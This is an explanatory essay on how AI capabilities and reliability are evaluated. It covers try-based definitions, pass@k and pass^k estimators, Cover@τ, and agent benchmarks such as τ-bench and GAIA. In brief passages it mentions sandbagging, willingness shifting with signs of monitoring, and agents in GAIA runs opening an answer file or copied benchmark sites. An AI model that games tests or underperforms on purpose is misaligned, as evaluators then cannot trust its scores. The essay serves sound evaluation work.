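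| Instruction before the question | Expected output if 23 becomes 24 | Expected output if "plus" replaces "+" | Best explanation of the original "57" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 57 | Adding the numbers |
| Always output 57 | 57 | 57 | Repeating a number |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | A random number | A random number | Picking at random |

Only the first model is trying to add. The second fails the test because its output doesn't change with the numbers, and the third fails because its output changes when the wording does. The evaluator can check the explanation of the second output by replacing 57 in the instruction with another number and seeing whether the output changes to match.

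One rewording may not be enough. If the third model is equally likely to pick any of the 11 whole numbers from 50 to 60, it has about a 9 percent chance of producing 57 again after one rewording, and a less than 1 percent chance of producing it both times after two separate rewordings.

A model can try to answer a question and still fail. Suppose it always forgets to carry when it adds, so it answers 52 when asked for 27 + 35. It gives the same answer if the question is reworded, and it answers 53 if the question is changed to 28 + 35. The model passes the test for trying, although every answer is wrong.

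The test detects memorisation only if the evaluator chooses the right changes. LOOK-UP would pass if the evaluator changed the falling time from two seconds to three and both times were in the table, because its output would change with the time and stay the same when the wording changed. Harding and Sharadin therefore require changes that would lead to different results under the rival explanations, such as a time that isn't in the table. If a heuristic gives the right answer in every possible case, they accept that Kevin has the ability and exercises it through the heuristic. If an auctioneer only shows him vases he has memorised, he can detect forgeries in that job even though he lacks the general ability.

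### The protocol in five steps

Harding and Sharadin combine their definition and test into an evaluation protocol:

1. Decide how to test the task, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Run every query through the model.
4. Check whether each output was a try, using a test chosen in advance, and discard the outputs that were not.
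5. Conclude that the model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions. Otherwise, conclude that it lacks it.

Suppose a model faces 1,000 queries, tries on 100 of them and succeeds on 90. Its raw success rate is 9 percent, but its success rate given that it tries is 90 percent. If only successes that result from trying count, the two rates are related as follows:

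P(success) = P(try) × P(success | try)

0.09 = 0.10 × 0.90

Step 4 removes the queries on which the model didn't try because the "if" in the definition should not be read as it is in elementary logic. There, "if the model tries, it succeeds" is true whenever the model doesn't try. On that reading, the statement would be true for 990 of the 1,000 queries (900 without a try and 90 successes), and a model that never tried would score 100 percent.

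According to Harding and Sharadin, putting worked examples in the prompt can make a model more likely to try the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it does try. Either might raise a 9 percent score. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between outputs, mostly lowers the probability that it tries harmful tasks. This training changes the model relatively little, and prompts or a small amount of further training can often undo its effects.

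### When the model tries only on easy queries

The 90 percent rate comes from 100 queries that the model in effect selected by trying them. If those were the easiest, the rate overstates how well the model would do on the rest. Suppose the 100 are sums of one-digit numbers, the other 900 are sums of ten-digit numbers, and the model would get only 10 percent of the long sums right. If it tried all 1,000 queries, it would then get 180 right, or 18 percent. Without an assumption about the 900 untried queries, the evaluator knows only that the rate on all 1,000 would be between 9 and 99 percent.

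Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the evidence is weaker when step 4 discards more outputs, and they warn against crediting a model with a broad ability if it tries on only a narrow range of queries. They suggest judging success in such cases partly by what happens inside the model. But their protocol doesn't correct the 90 percent figure. An evaluator could look for conditions in which the model tries more often, or claim only that the model can add one-digit numbers.

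A different approach is to measure difficulty directly. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues for measures of capability that don't depend on which mix of questions the evaluator happened to use. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, develop this into the main rival to Harding and Sharadin's definition. They define a capability as a disposition whose strength shows in how success changes as a task becomes more demanding:

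p(v | π, θ)

This is the probability of a behaviour v, given features of the situation π and properties of the system θ. In their arithmetic example, v is a correct answer, and π includes the number of steps, the number of digits and how much carrying the sum requires. The evaluator keeps the model fixed, varies these features, and plots the success rate. The resulting curve or surface could show, for example, the largest number of steps at which the model still usually succeeds.

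The evaluator must define the difficulty scale before testing the model. Otherwise a "hard" question is just one that models get wrong, and difficulty can't explain the errors. Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark average to measuring the temperature of tea with improvised indicators, such as a piece of chocolate that may or may not melt. If five of eight indicators respond, the tea's "temperature" is 62.5 percent. Hotter tea tends to score higher, but the number depends on which indicators were used.

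They treat willingness as separate from difficulty, which depends on task demands. Willingness depends on incentives, which might include the user's stated justification, how urgent the request seems, or signs that somebody is monitoring the conversation. Evaluators can vary these incentives too and plot a second curve. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues similarly distinguish capabilities from propensities. They define a capability as an underlying property that explains and predicts success, and having more of it never makes success less likely. A propensity may help only within a certain range. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper limit, and uses system prompts to push a model's tendencies up or down a seven-point scale from −3 to +3.

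A curve handles the mixture of easy and hard queries better than one conditional rate because it shows where success falls off. But evaluators still need to know whether the model was trying. If a model's success rate drops on sums of more than six digits, it may have given up on them, or it may have tried and made mistakes. Voudouris and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes tasks hard for language models. The difficulty of a sum can be measured by counting digits, but it is less clear what to count when the task is attacking a computer network.

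### Honest failures that look like not trying

The behavioural test can also discard genuine attempts. A model might get 60 percent of long additions right and miss the rest because it slips at random points in the calculation. Suppose an evaluator asks it 1,000 questions, then asks each again in different words. The model gets about 600 right the first time and repeats the right answer on about 360 of those. On the 400 it gets wrong at first, it will almost never make exactly the same mistake twice. If the evaluator keeps only the answers that stay the same after the rewording, about 360 remain and nearly all are correct. The model's success rate when it tries then seems to be close to 100 percent.

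A second model also gets 60 percent right, but its mistakes are systematic. When it gets a sum wrong, it gives the same wrong answer however the evaluator words the question, so all 1,000 outputs pass and its success rate stays at 60 percent. Both models were adding throughout and were equally accurate, but the literal test makes the erratic one look much better.

Harding and Sharadin's definition doesn't depend on the flawed test, which they present as only one way of applying it. An evaluator could instead ask whether addition best explains the model's whole pattern of answers, including how close its mistakes are to the correct sums. For an agent, the record of a run may show that it clearly tried and failed. The flaw matters for any task on which outputs vary from run to run, because a test that requires identical outputs treats that variation as a sign that the model wasn't trying.

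### Prompts that do the work

The ordinary definition and Harding and Sharadin's both require only that the model reliably succeed under some set of background conditions. An evaluator could exploit this by putting the answer in the prompt, as in "The answer is 57. What is 23 + 34?" Harding and Sharadin reply that a model repeating the answer isn't trying to add, so its successes don't count.

The reply works if the evaluator changes the right part of the prompt. Suppose the evaluator changes 23 to 24 but leaves the hint's answer at 57. A model that adds will answer 58, while one that copies the hint will answer 57. If the prompt-writing software also updates the hint to 58, both models will answer 58 and the test will not distinguish them. Memorised answers are similarly hard to detect when a company keeps its training data secret, because outsiders then have to find out indirectly what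 the model has seen. For example, they can give the model part of an answer and see whether it supplies the rest.

Capability is harder to judge when the prompt contains the method. Suppose a prompt fully explains column addition and the model follows the explanation. Its output depends on the numbers and not on the wording, so by the behavioural test the model is trying to add. But this doesn't establish whether the model could add before it received the explanation. A prompt normally counts as a background condition, although Harding and Sharadin suggest that especially complex software around a model should count as part of a new model. They also distinguish what a model can do from what a particular user can do with it. For example, if only an expert could write the necessary prompt, a model may be able to write malicious software even though an inexperienced programmer could not use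 it to do so.

Evaluators can limit which conditions count. If customers will use a model through a website, they can usually change only the prompt, so the evaluator can hold everything else fixed. For comparisons between models, however, Harding and Sharadin reject a single standard prompt, since a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. They recommend finding the conditions in which each model does best.

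Searching for the conditions under which a model does best can make it look more reliable than it is, because some conditions will score well by luck. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of success on every query, whatever the prompt, and an evaluator tries 20 prompts on ten queries each. If the results are independent, there is about a 19 percent chance that at least one prompt will score nine or ten out of ten. The evaluator can check whether a high score was luck by testing the highest-scoring prompt on new queries.

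Failures never fully rule out a capability defined in this way. One set of conditions that works is enough to show that the model has it, but an evaluator who tries several sets without success may have missed one that works. Step 5's conclusion that a model lacks the capability is therefore too strong, unless the evaluator has reason to think the search covered all the relevant conditions.

### What behaviour can't settle

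If two explanations of an output predict the same behaviour in every situation, no purely behavioural test can distinguish them. Harding and Sharadin give the example of understanding language versus tracking which words tend to occur together. For some tasks, it is also hard to find an irrelevant change. In translation, almost any change to the text alters the correct output. If a model has memorised a question, it is unclear how much an evaluator must reword it before it counts as new.

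For these reasons, Harding and Sharadin accept that evaluators may need to look inside the model, for instance by altering its internal representations and observing the effect. Some researchers are more sceptical of behavioural evidence. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) describes the rule they recommend to counter people's tendency to see minds everywhere. Under this rule, behaviour is no evidence of a general cognitive ability unless some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. Applied strictly, the rule would mean that without such a feature, passing any number of behavioural tests should not change an evaluator's confidence that the system has the ability.

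That would be too strict for many practical purposes. If a model adds correctly on every kind of sum a business uses, the buyer doesn't need to know how the model works inside. The internal explanation matters when the evaluator has to predict behaviour in untested situations, where two explanations that have led to the same predictions so far might lead to different ones.

### A model that never tries

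Lehrer's objection also applies to a case that Harding and Sharadin imagine, in which a developer trains a model so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to try to produce hate speech. It seems natural to say that the training has removed the ability. But it might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, and then their definition implies that it still has the ability. The protocol can't settle the question, because step 4 would discard every output.

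Harding and Sharadin suggest borrowing Mandelkern and colleagues' requirement that a suitable action be practically available. They propose that an action is available to a text model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. If that probability is zero under all conditions, the model lacks the ability.

Real training rarely makes a probability exactly zero, so the amendment makes availability a matter of degree. An action with a probability of one in a million is hardly available to someone who uses the model once, but someone who can run it millions of times may well see it. An evaluator who never sees the model try can't tell from that alone whether it can't do the task, has learned to refuse it, or is sandbagging.

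The location of the safeguard also matters. Harding and Sharadin say that if a separate filter blocks every harmful output, the model keeps its general ability but the model and filter together lack it. Voudouris and colleagues make the same point with a fragile glass in a protective box. They recommend stating which system an evaluation covers, because the box may fail or somebody may take the glass out.

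### How reliable is reliable?

Harding and Sharadin, like Jaster, set no fixed threshold for success. They note that the threshold depends on the capability, and that a model producing something like hate speech in a single situation may be cause for concern. Under the definition, the evaluator chooses the threshold and justifies it.

Some models from educational testing replace the single threshold with explicit error rates. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, describe one in which a student either has or lacks the skills that a question requires. A student who has them still gets the question wrong with a "slip" probability s, and one who lacks them gets it right with a "guess" probability g:

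P(right | has the skills) = 1 − s

P(right | lacks the skills) = g

If s is 10 percent and g is 25 percent, as it might be on a four-option test, someone with the skills is 3.6 times as likely to answer a question correctly as someone without them. They are about 600 times as likely to answer five in a row correctly, if the answers are independent. If a model has memorised the test, the answers aren't independent, and even a perfect score may provide little evidence of skill.

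Jo and Wilson argue that this problem is general, because theories built for people treat errors as random noise, whereas a model's errors often depend systematically on the circumstances. They propose adding terms for these effects:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed score on question i, θᵢ is the score that reflects the underlying capability, and εᵢ is random noise. The other terms are shifts caused by the wording x, the sampling settings h and the context c. (The functions s and g are unrelated to slips and guesses.) Repeating the same question under the same settings averages out the noise but not the shifts.

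The choice of theory also affects what a score means. Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks, using reworded questions. One Qwen model was equally accurate on two of the tasks, but a method that accounts for difficulty gave it a lower ability score on the task with easier questions. Two other methods scored the models' social reasoning differently from the same answers. One could attribute poor film recommendations only to weak social reasoning. The other could also attribute them to a lack of world knowledge, and it gave the models markedly higher scores.

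## Counting successes over repeated runs

Harding and Sharadin leave it to the evaluator to decide how often a model must succeed. Evaluators often postpone that decision by running each task many times and reporting how the successes fall. Three measures have become standard. Each starts from p, the chance that one run of a task succeeds under fixed background conditions:

pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

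pass^k = pᵏ

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each run, pass@k is the probability that it succeeds at least once in k runs, or 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that it succeeds on all k runs, or pᵏ. With p = 0.9 and k = 8, pass@8 is almost exactly 1, but pass^8 is only 0.43. The formulas assume that runs are independent and equally likely to succeed, as *Don't Pass@k* (2025) points out for pass^k. For a set of tasks, evaluators calculate the measure for each task and then average the results.

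### Estimating the measures

Evaluators don't know p. They run a task n times, count c successes, and use c/n as the estimate of pass@1. The standard estimates of the other two measures are:

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all groups of k recorded runs that contain only successes. The estimate of pass@k is the share that contain at least one success.

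Suppose a model succeeds in 7 of 10 runs and k is 3. There are 120 possible groups of three runs, of which 35 contain only successes and one contains only failures. The estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.292, and the estimate of pass@3 is 119/120, or 0.992.

Putting c/n in place of p in the original formulas gives biased estimates, meaning that they are wrong on average. Here it gives 0.343 for pass^3 and 0.973 for pass@3. The bias arises because the substitution is equivalent to drawing one of the ten runs, putting it back and drawing again, so the same success can count two or three times. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) proves that the standard estimate of pass@k is unbiased and shows that the substitution gives a value that is too low. For pass^k, the substitution gives a value that is too high.

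A small case shows why. If p is 0.5, the true value of pass^2 is 0.25. An evaluator who runs the task only twice will get one of these results:

| Successes in two runs | Probability | Shortcut, (c/n)² | Standard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Average result | | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The shortcut overstates pass^2 by half on average, because an overestimate of the success rate raises the square more than an equal underestimate lowers it. More runs reduce the error, and with ten instead of two, the shortcut's average falls to 0.275.

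An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in a particular case. In the table, the true value is 0.25, but the estimate is always 0 or 1. Evaluators therefore need many more than k runs for a steady estimate. Chen and colleagues used 200 runs per problem for values of k up to 100. With fewer than k runs, no unbiased estimate exists, so five runs of a task can't provide one for pass^8.

### Two models with the same average

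Suppose Model A always solves half of the tasks in a set and never solves the rest, while Model B solves every task half of the time. Both have an average success rate of 50%. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair to show that models with the same average can differ greatly in how reliably they solve each task.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
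| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

A buyer who needs the same few tasks done every day could rely on Model A for half of them and on Model B for none. A safety evaluator would worry more about Model B, because someone who tried each task eight times with it could almost certainly complete any task in the set.

The two models are equally likely to complete a list of different tasks. If a company picks eight tasks at random from a very large set and runs each once, either model has a 0.4 percent chance of completing all eight. But after one run of a task, the company knows whether to give Model A that task again, while it can't predict Model B's next result any better than before.

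So nobody can calculate pass^k from a benchmark's average score. Raising Model A's average of 0.5 to the eighth power gives 0.004, but its pass^8 is 0.5. The same calculation would also be far off for real agents. Bjarnason and colleagues report these results for two coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues that they ran ten times. The last two columns show what the results would be if every issue were equally hard for the agent.

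| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass@5 if equally hard | pass^5 if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

Both agents fall between Model A and Model B. They solve some issues nearly always and others nearly never, so five attempts help less than the average success rate alone would suggest, and five successes in a row are far more common. DeepSWE is closer to Model B, since it solved fewer than half as many issues in all five runs as in an average single run. In general, pass^k is at most pass@1 and at least pass@1 raised to the power k.

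Training can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, so that a model succeeds more often on a typical attempt but solves fewer problems than before when given 256 attempts at each. For this reason, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) compares models' pass@256 before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### Setting the required rate first

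A buyer may have a particular success rate in mind, such as 80 percent. Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure for this, called Cover@τ, which is the share of tasks that a model solves at a rate of at least τ:

Cover@τ = (number of tasks with p ≥ τ) / (number of tasks)

For Model A, Cover@τ is 0.5 at every τ above zero. For Model B, it is 1 up to τ = 0.5 and 0 after that. The area under the curve of Cover@τ against τ equals pass@1, so the two models have the same pass@1 despite their different curves.

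Pass@k is also an average of Cover@τ, but one that gives more weight to low rates:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ × Cover@τ dτ

With k = 8, about 90 percent of the weight in pass@k falls on success rates below 0.25. The same derivation works for pass^k with weights of kτᵏ⁻¹, which put about 90 percent on rates above 0.75. So pass@8 depends mainly on how many tasks the model solves at least occasionally, and pass^8 on how many it solves most of the time.

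When k is very large, pass@k can reflect guessing. Dragoi and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model solved every problem at least once. Uniform random guessing among 30 values would find the right one within 100 attempts about 97 percent of the time. The guessing is visible in the model's Cover@τ score, which fell quickly once the required success rate rose above a very low level.

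They then trained the Qwen model with several reinforcement-learning methods and tested it on mathematics problems that differed from those in training. These are some of the results, averaged over five kinds of problem:

| Version of the model | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| After GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| After GSPO | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
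| After KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The GRPO and GSPO versions had almost the same average. The GRPO version had more problems that it solved at least a fifth of the time, while the GSPO version had more that it solved at least four-fifths of the time. Which is better depends on whether the user can try each problem several times.

Cover@τ requires a good estimate of p for every task. If a model has a 70 percent chance of solving a task and an evaluator runs it five times, there is a slightly better than even chance that it will succeed four or five times, in which case the task will wrongly count towards Cover@0.8.

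Another measure, G-Pass@k, sets the required share of successes within a group of k runs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, define it as the chance that at least τk of the k runs succeed, rounding τk up to a whole number. The estimate adds up the groups that contain enough successes:

G-Pass@k(τ) = Σⱼ C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), for j from ⌈τk⌉ to k

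In the earlier case of seven successes in ten runs, 98 of the 120 possible groups of three contain at least two successes, so G-Pass@3 with τ = 0.5 is 0.817. The measure equals pass@k when τ is close to zero, because one success is enough, and pass^k when τ is 1, because every run has to succeed.

Liu and colleagues ran models 48 times on each of a set of math competition and exam problems, with k = 16. When half of the 16 answers had to be right, Qwen2.5-72B scored 47.3 percent and Mistral Large 39.4 percent. When all 16 had to be right, Mistral Large scored higher, at 32.9 percent to Qwen's 29.0 percent. The best model they tested, DeepSeek R1, solved 81.1 percent of the problems when it always chose the most probable token, but only 69.5 percent when all 16 answers had to be right. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the reversal between Qwen and Mistral now matters more than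 the scores.

### From Codex to τ-bench

Pass@k comes from research on code generation. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019, and Chen and colleagues at OpenAI popularized it in 2021 with Codex, a model that wrote short programs from descriptions. They checked the programs by running tests. Codex solved 28.8 percent of 164 problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2 percent with 100.

The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked. Codex-S, a further-trained version, solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5 percent when at least one of 100 attempts had to pass the tests. When the researchers picked one of those attempts without using the tests, choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token, the figure was 44.5 percent. An attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked and can keep trying, but a patient who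 gets ten different diagnoses from a chatbot has no such way to check which one is right.

Published values of pass@1 and pass@k may also come from different background conditions, because a developer may report each measure at its best temperature. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, so a large set of them is more likely to include a correct one.

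*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) later introduced pass^k for customer service, where a company needs every customer to get the right result. Its benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle and exchange a lamp. The agent talks to the customer, looks things up in a database and changes orders or bookings, following a written company policy. It succeeds if the database ends up in exactly the right state and its messages include the information the customer needed.

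The best agent that Yao and colleagues tested used GPT-4o and succeeded in 61.2 percent of runs on the shop tasks. Its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was below 25 percent. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only about 2 percent, so the agent must have handled some tasks dependably. The simulated customer had the same instructions in every run of a task. The agent's temperature was 0 and the customer's was 1, so much of the variation came from how the customer phrased things.

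Average scores have risen considerably since then. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, a collection of published results, listed Claude Opus 4.6 first on the shop tasks in August 2026, with 91.9 percent. But scores from different set-ups aren't comparable. In April 2026, a similar list from Steel had one model at 88.2 percent and two others, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about 63 percent, but those two were tested with GPT-5.2 playing the customer. Neither list's headline figures show how consistently a model succeeds over repeated runs. If 91.9 percent is an average over single runs, pass^8 could be anywhere from 51 percent, if all the tasks are equally hard, to 91.9 percent, if the model always fails the same tasks.

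Rabanser and colleagues report that other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, such as wrong answers in the scoring key. Repeated runs don't average out these errors. If the key is wrong, an agent that handles the request correctly will be marked as failing every time, so it will look unable to do the task.

### How much agents vary

Differences between runs affect comparisons between agents. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, surrounding software and temperature in 60,000 runs. For each combination, the best and worst scores from ten complete passes through SWE-bench Verified differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. A two-point improvement measured by running a benchmark once may therefore be only noise. The researchers calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine passes per agent,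 and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

An overall score can be steady while results on individual tasks vary, as in *AgentLens*. If an agent had an independent 50 percent chance of solving each of 500 tasks, its overall score would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, because lucky and unlucky results mostly cancel out. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs on a smaller version of the benchmark produced scores between 17.3 and 18.7 percent, yet the agent solved 32.7 percent of the tasks at least once.

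Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the coding agents' scores steadier, and it could lower them. With one type of surrounding software, DeepSWE solved an average of 31.4 percent of the issues at temperature 1 and 20.4 percent at temperature zero.

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models three times on each of 73 simulated emergencies in two types of light aircraft. The model reads instruments and sets controls while a human pilot flies. It has no access to the aircraft's emergency checklists and must rely on what it learned in training. It succeeds only if it reaches every required final setting without breaking a safety rule. The differences between runs involve individual steps of a procedure, and they came from the models, because the simulator always responds to the same actions in the same way.

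Of the 876 combinations of model and task, 268 (30.6 percent) had both successes and failures. This probably understates how many outcomes were uncertain, since a model with an 80 percent chance of succeeding at a task gets the same result three times in a row about half the time. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6 percent of runs and had a pass^3 of 53.4 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Max had nearly equal success rates (59.4 and 58.9 percent), but Qwen3.7-Max was more consistent, with a pass^3 of 50.7 percent compared with 42.5 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

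Yuan and colleagues also looked at the steps that models left out in failed runs. Depending on the model, between 44.4 and 89.2 percent of those steps appeared in at least one of the same model's other two runs of the task. The share was above half for 10 of the 12 models. So when a model left out a step, it usually wasn't simply because the model didn't know the step belonged in the procedure.

This doesn't show that the models could have completed the whole procedure. If a procedure has three steps and each of three runs leaves out a different one, every step appears in two runs but no run succeeds. Whether a model can perform all three steps together on request is a separate question.

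Other failures recurred because the model held a mistaken belief. The researchers read all 557 failed runs of four models that showed their reasoning. In 54.4 percent, the model left out a step it had performed elsewhere, or undid a correct setting, without explanation. In 39.1 percent, it gave a reason for an action that conflicted with the aircraft's handbook. One model left a standby battery off because it thought the procedure for an electrical fire required this. Unexplained errors were much rarer in the two stronger models, at 109 and 114, than in the two weaker ones, at 241 and 526. Errors with a stated reason varied much less, from 117 to 164. Extra attempts may succeed when the failure was an occasional slip, but they are less likely to help when the model holds the same mistaken belief in every run.

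### The Princeton reliability measures

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University treat consistency as one of four parts of reliability, along with robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results). They used 12 metrics to test agents on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning.

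Their measure of whether an agent gets the same result each time is:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Model A would therefore score 1, and Model B would score close to 0 given enough runs.

Unlike pass^k, this formula gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every time. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the project's latest results, includes one agent with an accuracy of 16.7 percent and an outcome consistency of 0.80, and another with an accuracy of 71.1 percent and an outcome consistency of 0.71. Most buyers would prefer the second agent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have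 more ways to approach a task. Smaller models may also score well because they fail the same tasks every time.

The number of runs also affects the score. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50 percent chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average, because successes and failures rarely split evenly and can't in an odd number of runs. The formula works as a summary of the runs that took place, which is how Princeton describes it, but it overstates how consistent future runs are likely to be. It replaced an earlier version that had a worse fault, which gave a score of zero to any task where the five results were not all the same.

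The tracker covers 15 agents built on models released between early 2024 and mid-2026:

| Company | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 (in two settings), GPT-5.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 |

In the newest models, accuracy is still rising faster than reliability. On τ-bench they were slightly more reliable than their predecessors, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The overall reliability score is an average of consistency, predictability and robustness, not a success rate. It also counts whether an agent takes similar actions and uses similar amounts of computing power each time, which may not matter to a buyer who cares only about the result. The average excludes safety, because good behaviour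 in most runs could hide a rare disaster.

Two features of the tests limit what the scores show. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which they acknowledge may overstate the reliability of agents that are most accurate at higher temperatures. In some earlier GAIA runs, agents could also open a file containing the correct answer, and some went straight to websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. Princeton has since blocked access to both. In December 2025 it also removed an agent from its separate *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's worked examples included test questions. An agent that looks up the answer may succeed in every run, so a high pass^k may not reflect skill.

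### What repeats of one prompt leave out

Evaluators usually calculate pass^k from runs that all start with the same prompt. Suppose a request can take ten equally common wordings, and an agent always succeeds with nine of them and always fails with the tenth. An evaluator who tests one of the nine will find a pass^k of 1 for every k. But if eight customers each choose a wording at random, the chance that the agent succeeds for all eight is 43 percent. The evaluator could estimate this chance by choosing a new wording at random for every run, or identify the wordings that cause failures by running each one several times.

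Rabanser and colleagues tested five rewordings of each task. They measured prompt robustness as accuracy with the new wordings divided by accuracy with the original, capped at 1. On the tracker, the 15 agents' scores range from 0.76 to 0.96. Most agents were more robust to faults the researchers introduced on purpose, such as tools that timed out or returned errors, than to rewording. On the fault test, 12 of the 15 scored at least 0.95.

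Even this measure can miss an effect of wording, because it compares two averages. If an agent solved half the tasks with the original wording and only the other half with the new wording, its accuracy would be 50 percent both times and its prompt robustness would be 1, even though the rewording changed the result on every task.

All three pass measures also ignore partial success. In *SaaS-Bench*, three runs of one task earned between 0 and 67.9 percent of the available credit, even though the software started in the same state each time. No run completed the task, so all three measures would be zero. In the aircraft tests, about two-thirds of failed runs met every critical goal but missed some other required setting. A buyer might accept some of these runs, depending on which settings were wrong.

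Changing the information in a request has a larger effect than rewording it. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and the other six made the goal, the background information or the rules ambiguous or missing. They tested five models, each with four different sets of surrounding software, three times on each version, for a total of 20,160 runs. Average success was 76.5 percent with complete instructions, 25.0 percent when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5 percent when it was missing.

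The models that did best with complete instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, came fourth and fifth out of five on average across the incomplete versions. The ranking on those versions also depended on the measure:

| Model | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.8% | 39.9% | 11.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 23.7% | 36.1% | 12.3% |

A high pass^3 with complete instructions would therefore have been a poor guide to how these agents handle vague ones. But not all of the low scores reflect a lack of ability. Huang and colleagues counted breaking a rule as a failure even when the instructions left that rule out. No agent succeeded in any of these runs, although the agents completed the work itself in 77.5 percent of them. Agents that asked the user for the missing information got no reply, so a run could also count as a failure when the agent sensibly stopped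 to ask.

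## Reliability on long tasks

A long task gives a model many chances to fail. In the simplest account, the task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p regardless of what happened before, and one mistake ruins the run:

P(success) = pⁿ

A 100-step task succeeds about 37 percent of the time if each step succeeds 99 percent of the time. The formula is the same as for pass^k, with steps in place of runs. It also applies to Kikkert's translator, whose small risk of error on each sentence adds up over a whole text.

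Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task that a model can complete at a chosen success rate s:

H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

Raising the success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 percent looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer. Requiring 99 percent success on the whole task, instead of 50 percent, makes the longest feasible task about 70 times shorter.

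The steps of a real task are rarely equally hard. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, that rate would imply about a 93 percent chance of success on each step, and an average attempt would get through 12 steps. The actual average was 17. Ten attempts are too few to rule out chance, but a higher average is what one would expect if some of the later steps were much harder than the rest.

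### METR's time horizon

The steps in real work are hard to count because two agents may divide the same job differently. The evaluation organisation METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

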